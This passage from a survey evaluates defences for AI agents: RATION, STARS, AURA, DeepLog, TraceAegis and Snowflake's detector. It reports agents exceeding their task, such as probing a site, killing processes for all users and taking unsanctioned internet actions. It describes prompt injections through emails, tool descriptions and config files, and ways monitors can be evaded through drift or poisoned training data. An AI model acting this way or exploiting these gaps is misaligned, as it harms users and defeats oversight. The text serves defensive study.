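When a call would take the agent past one of these behavioural limits, RATION holds the call and tells the agent to re-read the user's request. If the agent still considers the action necessary, it may propose it again. Meanwhile, RATION multiplies the limit by 1.5 so that it doesn't interrupt the agent at every subsequent call. Held calls don't count towards the total. Starting from a limit of 10 write and execute calls, an agent that always insists gets this far:

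| Interventions so far | Current limit | Next call that RATION holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11th |
| 1 | 15 | 16th |
| 2 | 22.5 | 23rd |
| 3 | 33.8 | 34th |
| 4 | 50.6 | 51st |
| 5 | 75.9 | 76th |

After five interventions, the limit is about 7.6 times the original. Twelve interventions are enough to allow 1,000 calls. The behavioural limits therefore slow a persistent agent but never stop it. The user's stated limits do not grow, so if the user allowed three emails, RATION blocks the fourth however often the agent proposes it.

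Whether a reminder is enough depends on why the agent exceeded the limit. An agent that has drifted from its task may return to it after re-reading the request, but one that has accepted an attacker's instruction as part of the task may just confirm that the action is necessary. Du and colleagues designed the rule for benchmarks that run without people, and they expect a live system to ask the user instead. But if the limit grew by the same rule, the system would ask less often as the total rose. Raising the limit by five calls each time would keep the questions regular, but the user would get 198 of them by the time the agent reached 1,000 calls.

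Running totals are also a poor defence against attacks that need few calls. Suppose a user asks an agent to deal with the morning's email, and one message contains an instruction to send a contract to an outside address. The user named no recipients, so there is no list of permitted addresses to enforce. The email tool is permitted for this kind of task, and one extra email is unlikely to exceed any limit. The totals also restart with every task, so an attacker who plants an instruction in the agent's memory can spread the harm over several tasks. A Splunk total for a user or machine would carry over between sessions, at least within its time window.

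### Tests of RATION

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four prompt injection benchmarks. In the table, an attack succeeds if the agent achieves the attacker's goal, and each pair of figures compares results without a defence to results with RATION.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap, GPT-5.4 | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
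| AgentDyn, GPT-4.1 | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB, GPT-4.1 | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

RATION prevented many attacks with little disruption to ordinary work. Some of the 13 other defences in the comparison were stricter. On DTap, only 11.2% of attacks succeeded against one that restricts the agent to a fixed set of tools, but the agent completed just 27.3% of its tasks under attack.

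Du and colleagues tested the older GPT-4.1 on AgentDyn and AgentDojo because almost no attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded there even without a defence (0.0% and 0.2%). DTap is therefore the more informative test for recent models, and its results vary a lot by type of work. RATION cut the attack success rate from 40.6% to 4.0% in customer service but only from 48.5% to 39.4% in medicine. It monitors tool calls but not what the agent writes to the user, so it can't prevent harm from a wrong answer.

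Running totals account for less of the improvement than RATION's name suggests. Du and colleagues added its rules one group at a time and measured the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Rules in force | DTap, telecom tasks | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| User's rules for single calls | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| … and user's limits on the whole task | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| … and list of permitted tools | 6.4% | 5.9% |
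| … and behavioural limits from past runs | 6.4% | 1.4% |

The user's own rules for single calls provided most of the protection. Totals helped on AgentDyn, especially those the user had stated. The behavioural limits prevented no further attacks on the telecom tasks, and on AgentDyn they lowered task completion under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%. Setting these limits at the 80th percentile or the highest past value, instead of the 95th percentile, changed the attack success rate by less than half a percentage point.

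The behavioural limits seem better suited to agents that go too far without an attacker. In one test, a web page that the agent needed was missing. Without a defence, the agent did something unsafe in 10 of 12 runs, typically by probing other parts of the site. With RATION, it did nothing unsafe in 12 runs. Each extra attempt looks reasonable on its own, but the attempts add up to far more activity than the task normally needs. With so few runs, however, zero failures is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22%.

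Attackers who knew how RATION works could revise each attack over as many as 200 runs, and their best method succeeded in 15.7% of telecom tasks, compared with 6.4% for the standard attacks. All the revised attacks that succeeded did so by altering the agent's tool descriptions, which RATION assumes are trustworthy. One altered description contained an instruction to round bills up, so the agent reported a bill of $75.89 as $80. Restoring the original descriptions before each run reduced the success rate to 1.2%, even after the attackers had adapted to that change.

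The quality of the past runs also matters. In the main tests, these were harmless runs of other tasks from the same benchmark, so they closely resembled the tasks RATION had to protect. When Du and colleagues instead used tasks invented by a language model, attack success rates changed by less than one percentage point, but on ASB the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 80.0% to 48.3%. A company's real logs may also contain undetected attacks, which could raise a limit or add a tool to the permitted list.

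### STARS: what a skill can do and what this call would do

RATION counts an agent's calls but doesn't rate how dangerous each one is. *STARS* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a rating for calls to an agent's skills. It separates capability risk (what a skill could do in general) from activation risk (how dangerous a particular call appears). For example, a skill that runs system commands is harmless when the user wants a list of files, but dangerous when a web page has told the agent to find passwords and send them elsewhere.

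The capability score depends on the skill's permissions, its description and its source. The activation score combines five signals, including the wording of the request, the sensitivity of the data, and whether untrusted content is flowing into an action such as sending a message. STARS scales both scores to between 0 and 1 and takes a weighted average:

risk score = 0.55 × capability + 0.45 × activation

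Suppose the command-running skill has a capability score of 0.7. If its activation score is 0.1 for the file list and 0.9 for the passwords, the risk scores are 0.43 and 0.79. In one setting that Zhang and colleagues tested, STARS flags a call for review at 0.60 and blocks it at 0.75, so it would allow the file list and block the password theft.

The researchers tested the scores on two sets of 450 calls. One set contained familiar kinds of attack, and the other contained only prompt injections, which were absent from the data used for tuning. Suppose a reviewer has time to check the 45 calls with the highest scores in each set. From the published rates, the number of high-risk calls among them would be about:

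| Ranking method | Familiar attacks (76 high-risk calls) | New prompt injections (164 high-risk calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8 | 16 |
| Capability only | 9 | 4 |
| Activation only | 8 | 24 |
| Both | 9 | 25 |

Looking at the individual call clearly helped on prompt injections, while ranking by capability alone did much worse than chance. No method did much better on familiar attacks than picking calls at random. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the activation score is most useful for deciding what to review and should not replace checks on the skills. More than a third of the calls in the second set were high-risk, a far larger share than a reviewer would find among live calls.

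Thresholds and weights matter as much as the ranking. Zhang and colleagues compared the setting above with a stricter one that gives activation more weight, triggers a review at 0.30 and blocks at 0.35. On the new prompt injections, the stricter setting caught 52% of malicious calls, up from 16%. But it also blocked 34% of harmless calls, up from none, and task completion fell from 89% to 51%.

The scores are not probabilities of harm, although they run from 0 to 1 and Zhang and colleagues call the combined version "calibrated". Their target values come from labels (allow, review or block) adjusted by a formula, and the researchers say the result is not a direct probability of a successful attack. The combined scores were also far from these targets, with an average calibration error of about 0.3 on the new prompt injections.

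### AURA and comparing scores across systems

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, want scores that different organisations can compare. AURA rates each action on several dimensions, such as privacy, consent and reversibility. A language model gives each a risk between 0 and 1, and people can correct it. If s_d is the risk on dimension d and u_d is that dimension's weight, the score for an action in a single context is:

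score = 100 × (u₁ × s₁ + u₂ × s₂ + …) ÷ (u₁ + u₂ + …)

With the paper's example thresholds, AURA automatically approves actions that score below 30, applies safeguards to those between 30 and 60, and refers anything higher to a person. In the main example, a web agent is about to submit personal data to create an account. The action scores 58, so the agent must first confirm the email address with the user and verify the user's identity. The example shows how an operator would use the score, but not whether actions that score 58 cause harm more often than those that score 30.

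To save time, AURA stores its assessments and reuses them when the same action comes up again. For similar actions, it reassesses only the parts of the context that differ. This relies on AURA detecting every relevant difference, such as the agent having opened a confidential file two steps earlier.

Dividing by the total weight puts every score on the same scale. Satta Chiris and Mishra argue that this makes scores comparable across tasks and systems, so that organisations can share thresholds, but a score's meaning still depends on which dimensions an organisation rates. Suppose one company rates an action only on privacy and gives it a risk of 0.9, for a score of 90. Another company gives it the same privacy rating but also rates it at 0.1 on four other dimensions, all with equal weight. Its score is 100 × (0.9 + 0.4) ÷ 5 = 26. The first company's system would refer the action to a person,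 and the second company's would approve it automatically.

AURA partly addresses this by also measuring how unevenly the risk is spread. This measure would be 64 out of 100 for the second company, and the paper recommends a targeted review when the average is low but a few risks are high. However, the example thresholds don't use this measure, so any action that scores below 30 is approved. Even if they did use it, two companies could only share a threshold safely if they had checked how often actions above it led to harm in each company's systems.

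## Anomaly detection by machine learning: DeepLog and later tests

The scores in the previous section depend on people deciding in advance what makes an event suspicious. Anomaly detection instead learns from records of normal behaviour. *DeepLog* (Min Du, Feifei Li and colleagues, 2017) treats a computer's log like a language and predicts each line from the lines before it.

### Predicting the next event

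Most log lines are a fixed piece of text with a few details filled in. DeepLog strips out the details, so "Took 10 seconds to build instance" becomes the event type "Took * seconds to build instance". The two main systems in the DeepLog tests had only 29 and 40 event types.

An LSTM, the neural network for sequences mentioned earlier, then learns to predict the next event type from the most recent ones. Suppose a cloud service deletes a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and logs five events in order: terminating, destroyed, deleting files, deletion complete, time taken. If the network looks at two events at a time, this log gives it three training examples:

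| Two most recent events | Next event |
|---|---|
| Terminating, destroyed | Deleting files |
| Destroyed, deleting files | Deletion complete |
| Deleting files, deletion complete | Time taken |

In use, the network assigns a probability to every event type that could come next. In an invented example, after "terminating" and "destroyed", it gives 0.90 to "deleting files", 0.07 to "time taken", 0.02 to "deletion complete" and 0.001 to "error". DeepLog accepts the next event if it is among the g most probable. With g = 2, it accepts "deleting files" or "time taken" but raises an alarm for "error". Du, Li and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an error appeared after the service had destroyed a machine and before it deleted the files.

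Separate LSTMs check the numbers in the log lines, including the time since the previous line. When the researchers slowed the network between two machines, DeepLog flagged the unusually long build times.

DeepLog assumes that attackers can't alter the logs and that an attack leaves a trace in them. But an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and opens a few files might leave a log that looks normal.

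### Results on the HDFS log

The main test used a log from HDFS, a file system that spreads data over many machines. The log has 11.2 million lines, grouped into sessions that each follow one block of data. Experts had labelled about 2.9% of the sessions as abnormal. Du, Li and colleagues trained DeepLog on 4,855 normal sessions, less than 1% of the total, with a window of ten events and g = 9. Its precision was 0.95, and its recall (the share of abnormal sessions it caught) was 0.96. It wrongly flagged 833 of 553,366 normal sessions, or 0.15%. Checking a line took about a millisecond.

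The choice of g has a large effect. With g = 5, DeepLog missed only one abnormal session, and 99.8% of normal events passed. But a session has about 20 events, so up to 4% of normal sessions could contain an event that fails. That would cause as many as 22,000 false alarms, more than the number of abnormal sessions in the test.

The abnormal HDFS sessions involve faults such as failed writes, so detecting them is weak evidence that a system can detect intruders. DeepLog also found five of six suspicious activities in network logs from a 2011 competition, with one false alarm. An intrusion detector had already recorded signs of four of the five in its log.

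### Simple methods on the same logs

The DeepLog paper includes a much simpler method, an ordinary Markov chain, which predicts each event from the previous one alone by counting how often one follows another. It did nearly as well as the neural network. *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets* (Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger, 2023) examined six public datasets, found that most of the anomalies have little to do with the order of events, and concluded that high detection rates on these datasets don't require advanced methods.

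Their published code, *anomaly detection log datasets*, includes results for several simple detectors. The table compares two of them with the DeepLog paper's results on HDFS. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLog, using the last ten events | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Markov chain, using the last event | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
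| Counts of each event type, ignoring order | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| New event types or unusual session length | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

Counting works because the normal sessions are very similar. More than half of them share the same counts of every event type, so a session with a missing or extra event stands out regardless of the order of events. The two studies used slightly different training samples, but if counting matches an LSTM on a dataset, results on that dataset can't show that the LSTM learned anything useful about sequences.

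An even simpler rule worked on BGL, the log of the Blue Gene/L supercomputer. The rule flags every event type that doesn't appear in a random 1% of the normal lines, and *anomaly detection log datasets* reports that it reached an F1 of 0.993. A detector that scores 0.99 on this log therefore does no better than a list of familiar messages.

### Test data that repeat the training data

High scores can also come from the way researchers divide the data. In *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning*, Le and Zhang (2022) note that DeepLog and a similar system reported F1 scores above 0.9 on HDFS and BGL, but argue that such studies overlook important aspects of evaluation. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp and colleagues (2020) looked beyond logs, examining 30 papers from leading security conferences, and found that errors in design and evaluation were widespread.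 Their experiments showed that a single such error can make performance look unrealistically good.

Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, measured how much the division matters. They first split each dataset at random into training and test sets. With this split, 99.95% of the HDFS test sessions had exactly the same event counts as some training session, so a detector could succeed by recognising repeats. They then kept all HDFS sessions with identical counts on the same side of the split. For BGL, they trained on the first 70% of the log and tested on the last 30%. These are the worst and best average F1 scores among six detectors:

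| Log | Division into training and test data | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDFS | Random | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| HDFS | Identical counts kept together | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| BGL | Random | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| BGL | Earlier data for training, later data for testing | 0.27 | 0.49 |

The last row is closest to live use, where a detector can only learn from the past. A detector would get an F1 of 0.49 if about half its alarms were real and it caught about half the anomalies. These are the most recent results on the two logs. Unlike DeepLog, the detectors trained on labelled anomalies as well as normal behaviour, which gave them an advantage.

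The ranking also changed. With identical counts kept together, logistic regression on event counts, the simplest of the six detectors, performed best on HDFS. The best detector on the later part of BGL used the words in each message, which gives it some chance of handling new event types. But 418 of the 1,222 new event types contained no familiar words when they first appeared.

### Detectors that learn from system activity

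Logs contain only what programmers chose to record. Provenance-based detectors use more detailed records of the files each program opened, the other programs it started and the addresses it connected to. They arrange these records in a graph, with programs, files and connections as nodes and the actions between them as edges, then learn what normal activity looks like.

In *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, Bilot and colleagues (2025) reimplemented eight leading detectors of this kind and found that they weren't viable in practice, although recent studies had reported near-perfect detection. *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025) summarizes this and a related study, and lists nine shortcomings. For example, some detectors had learned from the test data, some gave very different results when run twice with the same settings, and researchers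 often tuned their own system but not the ones they compared it with.

Some earlier evaluations also mislabelled harmless nodes by counting every node within two steps of an attack as malicious. If a malicious program reads a shared system file, every harmless program that reads the same file is two steps away, and flagging it counts as a success. The researchers checked the attacks by hand and found only 41 to 123 malicious nodes per dataset, where earlier work had labelled thousands. A security analyst investigating thousands of nodes would spend nearly all that time on harmless ones.

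The researchers then tried simpler designs, using more than 453 days of computing time. This led to Velox, which processes one action at a time. It converts the names of the two nodes (such as a file path and a command) into numbers, and a small neural network predicts the type of action between them. The worse the prediction, the higher the anomaly score. Velox and Orthrus, a more complex detector from the same group, were the only ones to find every attack with high precision at the level of individual nodes. Both had nearly perfect scores on a measure that rewards finding all attacks with few false alarms, but Velox needed far less time and memory.

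These are the best results in the comparison, but Bilot and Pasquier question them. One of the datasets contains only three attacks. The ordinary activity in the data is partly synthetic and the attacks are conspicuous, which makes both easier to recognise than in a real company. Bilot and Pasquier hadn't expected file names and commands alone to reveal sophisticated attacks so well, which made them doubt that the datasets are realistic.

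### Unusual is not the same as malicious

Better datasets would not resolve a more basic objection, which *Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) raised about network intrusion detection. Machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble its training examples. A spam filter, for instance, is trained on both spam and ordinary email. An anomaly detector is trained only on normal examples and has to treat everything else as suspicious. That would make sense only if the examples covered all normal behaviour, and network traffic varies too much for them to do so.

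They also pointed to the serious consequences of errors. A poor film recommendation does little harm, but a false alarm wastes an analyst's time and a missed attack can be a disaster. Another problem they raised was the "semantic gap" between an anomaly and its meaning, as with the nightly backup in the previous section.

One reply is to narrow the task, since the normal behaviour of a payroll program is easier to describe than that of a whole network. Lecture slides from a Stanford course that cites Sommer and Paxson recommend reducing a detector's scope. They also recommend classification, which trains on known attacks as well as normal activity, over outlier detection. Classification gives the detector a direct way to tell harmful events from odd ones, but makes it less suited to detecting new kinds of attack, which is the main attraction of anomaly detection.

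Another response is to make the alarms easier to interpret. DeepLog builds a diagram of each task's usual steps and shows where a flagged session departed from them. In the deletion example, an administrator would see that the error came after the machine was deleted but before its files were. This helps to diagnose a fault, but it wouldn't show whether someone caused it on purpose.

The objection is weakest where an operator wants to know about anything unusual. A failed write in a file system is worth repairing whether or not an attacker caused it, so anomaly detection suits HDFS well. In security, an alarm from the same detector needs further evidence to justify a disruptive response.

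### Drift and contaminated training data

Normal behaviour changes as people update software and take on new work, a problem called drift. Many of the event types in BGL appear only during certain periods. When Du, Li and colleagues trained DeepLog on the first 1% of the normal lines, it caught every anomaly but also flagged 40.1% of the later normal lines, for a precision of 0.16. Training on the first 10% only lowered the share of normal lines flagged to 38.2%. The simple rule for new event types flagged only 0.1% of normal lines, but its training sample came from the whole period, including lines that a live detector would not yet have seen.

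If a user reports that an alarm was false, DeepLog adjusts its network to accept that sequence. With these corrections, the false-alarm rate after training on 1% of the data fell to 1.7% and precision rose to 0.82. But 1.7% of about 4.36 million normal lines is roughly 74,000 false alarms, and the experiment assumes that somebody corrects each one. At ten seconds per alarm, that would take more than 200 hours.

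Corrections can also teach a detector to ignore attacks. If an analyst dismisses a real intrusion as a false alarm, DeepLog learns to treat similar events as normal. An attacker who knows that a detector keeps learning could change their behaviour gradually, so that no single step looks unusual.

The original training data may also be contaminated, since an intruder might already have been in the network when recording began. DeepLog's top-nine rule is vulnerable to this because, in normal HDFS sessions, an average of about nine different event types follow any given type. Even a few malicious examples in the training data could therefore put an event in the top nine.

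Orthrus sets its alarm threshold at the highest anomaly score in a set of supposedly normal data. Suppose ordinary events score up to 3, but the set contains an unnoticed attack that scores 9. The threshold is then 9, so a later attack that scores 8 raises no alarm. Using a percentile instead, such as the 99.9th, would reduce the effect of a single attack event in the data, but it would guarantee some false alarms. Running existing detectors over the training data removes the attacks they recognise but leaves the unknown ones that anomaly detection is supposed to find.

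### From an anomaly score to a probability

Calculating an expected loss requires the probability of an attack, which an anomaly score doesn't provide. DeepLog's network estimates how probable an event is in a normal session. To get the probability of an attack from that estimate, Bayes' rule also requires the probability of the same event during an attack and the prior probability of an attack.

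Suppose one session in 1,000 is malicious, and a certain command appears in one in 1,000 harmless sessions. If attackers use the command in 20% of their sessions, seeing it raises the probability of an attack from 0.1% to about 17%. If they use it only as often as everyone else, the probability stays at 0.1%. If an attack would cost $500,000, the expected loss is about $83,000 in the first case and $500 in the second. A detector trained only on normal sessions would give both cases the same score.

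Estimating how often attackers use the command requires examples of attacks, and anomaly detection was meant to work without them. An organisation could instead record what its investigators find at each level of the score, as with the point totals in the previous section. Real attacks are rare, so collecting enough results takes a long time, and drift can make the results obsolete before then.

Anomaly scores from different kinds of data are also difficult to put on a common scale, and doing so requires purpose-built solutions, according to *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (2026). A score of 5 from a file server and a 5 from a login system may correspond to different risks, so adding them or ranking them together can mislead.

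### TraceAegis: learning an agent's normal tool calls

The same approach can be applied to an AI agent's tool calls. In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) use two agents, one that directs patients to the right clinic department and one that submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. TraceAegis needs only the tools' inputs and outputs and the order of the calls, so it works without access to the agent's reasoning.

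TraceAegis first learns from normal trajectories which tools come before which others. The clinic agent, for example, looks up the patient's symptoms, analyses them and then consults one or more departments. The departments can come in any order, so TraceAegis splits a visit to orthopaedics and psychiatry into two units. A language model then summarises the units as rules, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

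TraceAegis checks a new trajectory in two stages. It first checks the order of the steps, and would flag an agent that consults a department before looking up the symptoms. If the order is familiar, it checks the content against the rules, and would flag an agent that sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist.

The researchers generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal trajectories for each agent. Half of the abnormal ones follow a sequence that never occurs in the normal data, and the other half follow a familiar sequence with the wrong content. The researchers compared TraceAegis with language models that judged the trajectories without it. The table shows the two strongest of these models. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

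| Agent and model | Model alone: caught | Model alone: false alarms | TraceAegis: caught | TraceAegis: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 5% | 96% | 3% |
| Clinic, GPT-OSS-120B | 78% | 2% | 97% | 8% |
| Purchasing, DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 4% | 93% | 7% |
| Purchasing, GPT-OSS-120B | 49% | 2% | 93% | 6% |

TraceAegis caught many more anomalies than the model alone, but it also raised more false alarms in three of the four cases. With a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, it flagged 22% of the normal purchasing trajectories. Its lowest false-alarm rate was about 1%, on purchasing trajectories with Gemini-2.0-Flash. Even that would be high in live use because of the base-rate problem. If one trajectory in 1,000 were abnormal, only about 8% of the flagged trajectories would be abnormal.

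The comparison leaves out simple methods like the one that did so well on HDFS. A rule that flags every unfamiliar sequence would catch half of the abnormal trajectories by definition, though it would also flag harmless new ones. Length might also help, since the clinic agent's normal trajectories average 4.7 calls, while abnormal ones average 3.4 when the sequence is new and 6.6 when it is familiar. Without such baselines, it is unclear how much of the result depends on TraceAegis's more elaborate design. Removing parts of that design did lower performance, however. For example, without the step that splits trajectories into units, F1 on the clinic agent fell from 0.965 to 0.756 with DeepSeek-V3.

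Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on an agent that a technology company uses to find software vulnerabilities. The company's security testers manipulated the agent's workflow, for example by hiding instructions in a configuration file so that the agent wrote its report before verifying its findings. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 of these anomalies. This is better evidence than the generated trajectories because the agent was in real use. However, all 140 cases were deliberate manipulations, so the result does not measure how often TraceAegis would interrupt ordinary work.

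The TraceAegis paper presents its method as an analysis of completed runs. The order check could in principle run before each call, but an anomaly that appears only in a tool's output could be detected only after the tool had run. By design, new data can add to the relationships that TraceAegis has learned between tools but can't invalidate them, so one malicious trajectory in the training data could make TraceAegis permanently accept a harmful sequence.

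*SentinelAgent* (2025) needs no recorded runs. It builds a graph of a team of agents from their roles, tasks and tool descriptions, and uses their permissions and known weaknesses to infer which behaviour would be abnormal. Reviews of live operation then add new attack patterns and adjust the thresholds. Such a monitor can start on the first day, but at that point it relies on descriptions of what the agents are supposed to do. If those descriptions are incomplete, harmless but undocumented behaviour may look like an attack.

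### Why agents are harder to profile than servers

The clinic and purchasing agents follow fixed workflows, so they are more like servers than general assistants. The clinic agent can consult 18 departments, but it always begins with the same steps. An assistant with 20 tools and no fixed workflow could make five calls in 3.2 million different sequences, even ignoring what it writes in each call. Its owner might record thousands of runs and still see new sequences every day, most of them harmless.

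When a search fails, an agent may also improvise by trying another tool, writing a short script or asking the user, and it may choose differently the next time. A server that suddenly did any of these things would deserve investigation, but people want this flexibility from an agent. A detector that flags every departure from normal behavior would flag useful improvisation, while one that allows every workaround might miss an agent bypassing a security control.

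Separate profiles for separate kinds of task would reduce the variety, just as RATION sets different limits for scheduling and payments. But each profile would have fewer runs to learn from, and a request such as "sort out my trip" may span several kinds of task, including calendar changes, email and a payment. A detector could also ignore the order of calls and learn a few facts about their effects, such as which addresses an agent normally writes to. These facts would be easier to learn, but the detector would miss an attack that sends the wrong file to a familiar address.

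Replacing the language model can also suddenly make a learned profile wrong, as it can with ProbGuard's chain. If a new model in the clinic agent consulted the list of departments before analysing the symptoms, TraceAegis would flag every trajectory, even though the advice might be just as good. The clinic could run the new model on old cases and have someone check the results before using them as training data. Without that check, any new fault in the model would become part of the normal profile.

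## Screening AI agents in live use: Snowflake's detector

In October 2026, Snowflake, which runs a cloud platform for business data, described Dangerous Agent Activity Detection, a detector that screens the AI agents its staff use every day. Most of the tests described so far used benchmarks, simulations or recorded runs. Snowflake plans to offer the detector to customers. All the performance figures are the company's own.

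The detector looks for agents that go beyond a legitimate task and for people who deliberately misuse an agent. For example, an agent investigating an outage might move from approved diagnostics to breaking into another system, or a malicious employee might split an attack into requests that each look harmless.

### A cheap model, then a stronger one

A small, inexpensive model reads every trajectory and discards those it rates as harmless. A stronger model then reads the rest, with added information such as the user's role and permissions. Each model returns a decision, the evidence for it, a short explanation and a confidence score. Software removes access keys and user identities from the trajectories.

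The first stage is meant to save money. Suppose the cheap model costs $0.01 per trajectory, the strong one costs $0.50, and the cheap one sends 2% of trajectories to the strong one. Screening 18,000 trajectories would then cost $360, compared with $9,000 if the strong model screened them all.

The drawback is that the second stage never examines the trajectories that the first lets through. If each stage catches 90% of the harmful trajectories that reach it, the two together catch only 81%. In Snowflake's description, the second stage gets the extra context, so that context can help remove false alarms but can't help catch what the first stage missed. One of the company's examples is a support agent that sends restricted financial data to a user who isn't allowed to see it. A model that doesn't know the user's permissions might take this for an ordinary reply.

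According to a separate Snowflake text, the detector splits a long session into overlapping pieces and combines the findings at the end. It records a model error or a garbled answer as a failure, so that a broken detector isn't mistaken for one that found no threats.

### Four sets of results

Snowflake's two texts report results from four groups of data:

| Data | What the detector flagged | What reviewers found |
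|---|---|---|
| 610 flagged sessions from a snapshot of internal data | All 610, by selection | 21 confirmed, 2 candidates, 26 that needed more context, 561 cases of authorised work |
| About 12,000 trajectories from engineers | 3 people | 1 confirmed case of rogue agent activity |
| About 6,000 sessions of authorised attack testing | No alerts | No confirmed cases reported |
| Live use, about 18,000 trajectories a day | Less than 0.2% | Not reported |

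In the first group, about 3.4% of the flagged sessions were confirmed detections. The share would be 8.0% if all 28 unresolved sessions were also harmful. Most of the other flagged sessions were legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. Some of the confirmed cases were attempts that other controls had blocked, so not all of them did damage. Snowflake warns that these figures don't measure accuracy in production, because the detector itself selected the sessions, the reviewers applied a conservative standard, and 26 cases remained unresolved.

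A precision of 3.4% can still be useful, like the 9% alert in the base-rate example. But the company doesn't report how many sessions the snapshot contained, so we can't tell how much a flag raises the probability of harm. If each review took 15 minutes, the 610 flagged sessions would take about 150 hours, or seven hours for each confirmed case.

The engineers were a comparison group in which Snowflake expected little dangerous activity. In the confirmed case, an agent had terminated a process for every user of a cloud workspace. The other two people were doing software development that looked like an attempt to map a network. With one confirmed case among three people, the true precision could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

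The attack testers were employees whose job was to look for weaknesses, and their trial lasted three weeks. The detector initially found risky activity by every tester, but it issued no alerts once it had taken the authorised scope of their work into account. This is useful because a detector without that information would have interrupted them constantly. However, a detector that ignored all testers would also have issued no alerts. Sessions in which a tester or an agent deliberately went beyond the authorised scope would distinguish the two, but Snowflake doesn't report including any.

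In live use, a rate below 0.2% means fewer than 36 flagged trajectories a day. Reviewing 36 at 15 minutes each would take nine hours, a little more than one person's working day.

### Why the results can't be combined

The data don't justify using the reviewed sessions to estimate how many harmful trajectories the detector finds each day. Multiplying 36 flags by 3.4% would give about one, and using the engineers' result of one in three would give 12.

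The review counted sessions, while the trial with engineers counted people, so an engineer with 200 harmless trajectories and one suspicious one would count as one flagged person. Testers also behave differently from most engineers because they imitate attackers as part of their job. Snowflake doesn't report whether any of the 610 sessions came from the two trials or from live use.

The texts may not describe the same detector. One text covers cyberattacks, biological threats and breaches of company policy, by agents as well as users. According to the Snowflake text with the 610 sessions, the current detector focuses on cyber misuse that can be traced to a user and isn't a general detector of agents that stray from their task.

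### Estimating the missed cases

The four results do not include the share of harmful trajectories that the detector missed. In live use, the detector leaves more than 17,960 trajectories unflagged each day. If one in a thousand of those were harmful, it would miss about 18 a day, and the published figures would be the same.

People could estimate the number by reviewing a random sample of unflagged trajectories, but harmful ones are probably so rare that the sample would have to be very large. If reviewers checked 300 and found none harmful, they could say with 95% confidence only that at most 1% of unflagged trajectories are harmful, or about 180 a day. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000, or fewer than two a day, would require checking about 30,000 and finding none harmful, which would take 7,500 hours at 15 minutes each.

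Snowflake used a less laborious check in its evaluation. Three reasoning models independently reviewed every trace, including those the detector had rated harmless, and people examined the cases on which the models disagreed. This could have found some of the cases the detector missed, but Snowflake doesn't publish how many it found. The check would overlook any harmful trace that all three models rated harmless, and language models may well make the same mistakes, as with the second reviewer in the insurance workflow.

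Another approach is to run staged attacks through the live system without telling the reviewers. The share the detector catches is a direct estimate of its detection rate, but only for attacks like the staged ones.

In a list of plans, Snowflake also mentions 98.2% accuracy and a median delay under a second with fast decision models, but it doesn't describe a test behind these numbers. High accuracy would also be weak evidence that the detector catches harmful trajectories, because they are rare.

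### Authorisation as evidence

Snowflake's staff reviewed the 610 sessions and found that neither the technique an agent used nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for context. Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose that, in either group below, one session in 1,000 is malicious and half of malicious sessions scan the network. Suppose also that 0.1% of accountants' harmless sessions scan it, perhaps because of a misconfigured program, compared with 80% of attack testers' harmless sessions. A session that scans the network then has about a 33% chance of being malicious if it is an accountant's, but only about a 0.06% chance if it is a tester's.

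| User's role | Probability of malice before the scan | After the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 0.1% | 33% |
| Attack tester | 0.1% | 0.06% |

The same scan is strong evidence against the accountant's session and slightly reassuring about the tester's. But this makes a tester's account attractive to an intruder, because an attack from that account looks like ordinary work. More specific context reduces this problem, because a detector that knows which machines the tester may attack today can treat a scan of any other machine as suspicious.

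Safety systems that lack context can also block defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company, which hosts AI models and datasets, investigated an intrusion into its systems in July. Its analysts first tried commercial language models, but the providers' safety filters blocked their requests for containing real attack commands. The filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The analysts then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model they could run on the company's own computers.

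The context the detector needs may also get lost before it arrives. A request can pass from a person to an application, then to an agent, a tool and a database. If every agent uses the same service account, the database's log doesn't show who asked for the data. Bhushan (2026, *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*) argues that a record of who authorised an action should accompany it through every step, and that permissions should only narrow along the way.

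Bhushan's main example comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet without escaping from their test environment. The environment's technical permissions allowed these actions, so a monitor that checked only those permissions would not have flagged them.

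### Google's and OpenAI's monitors

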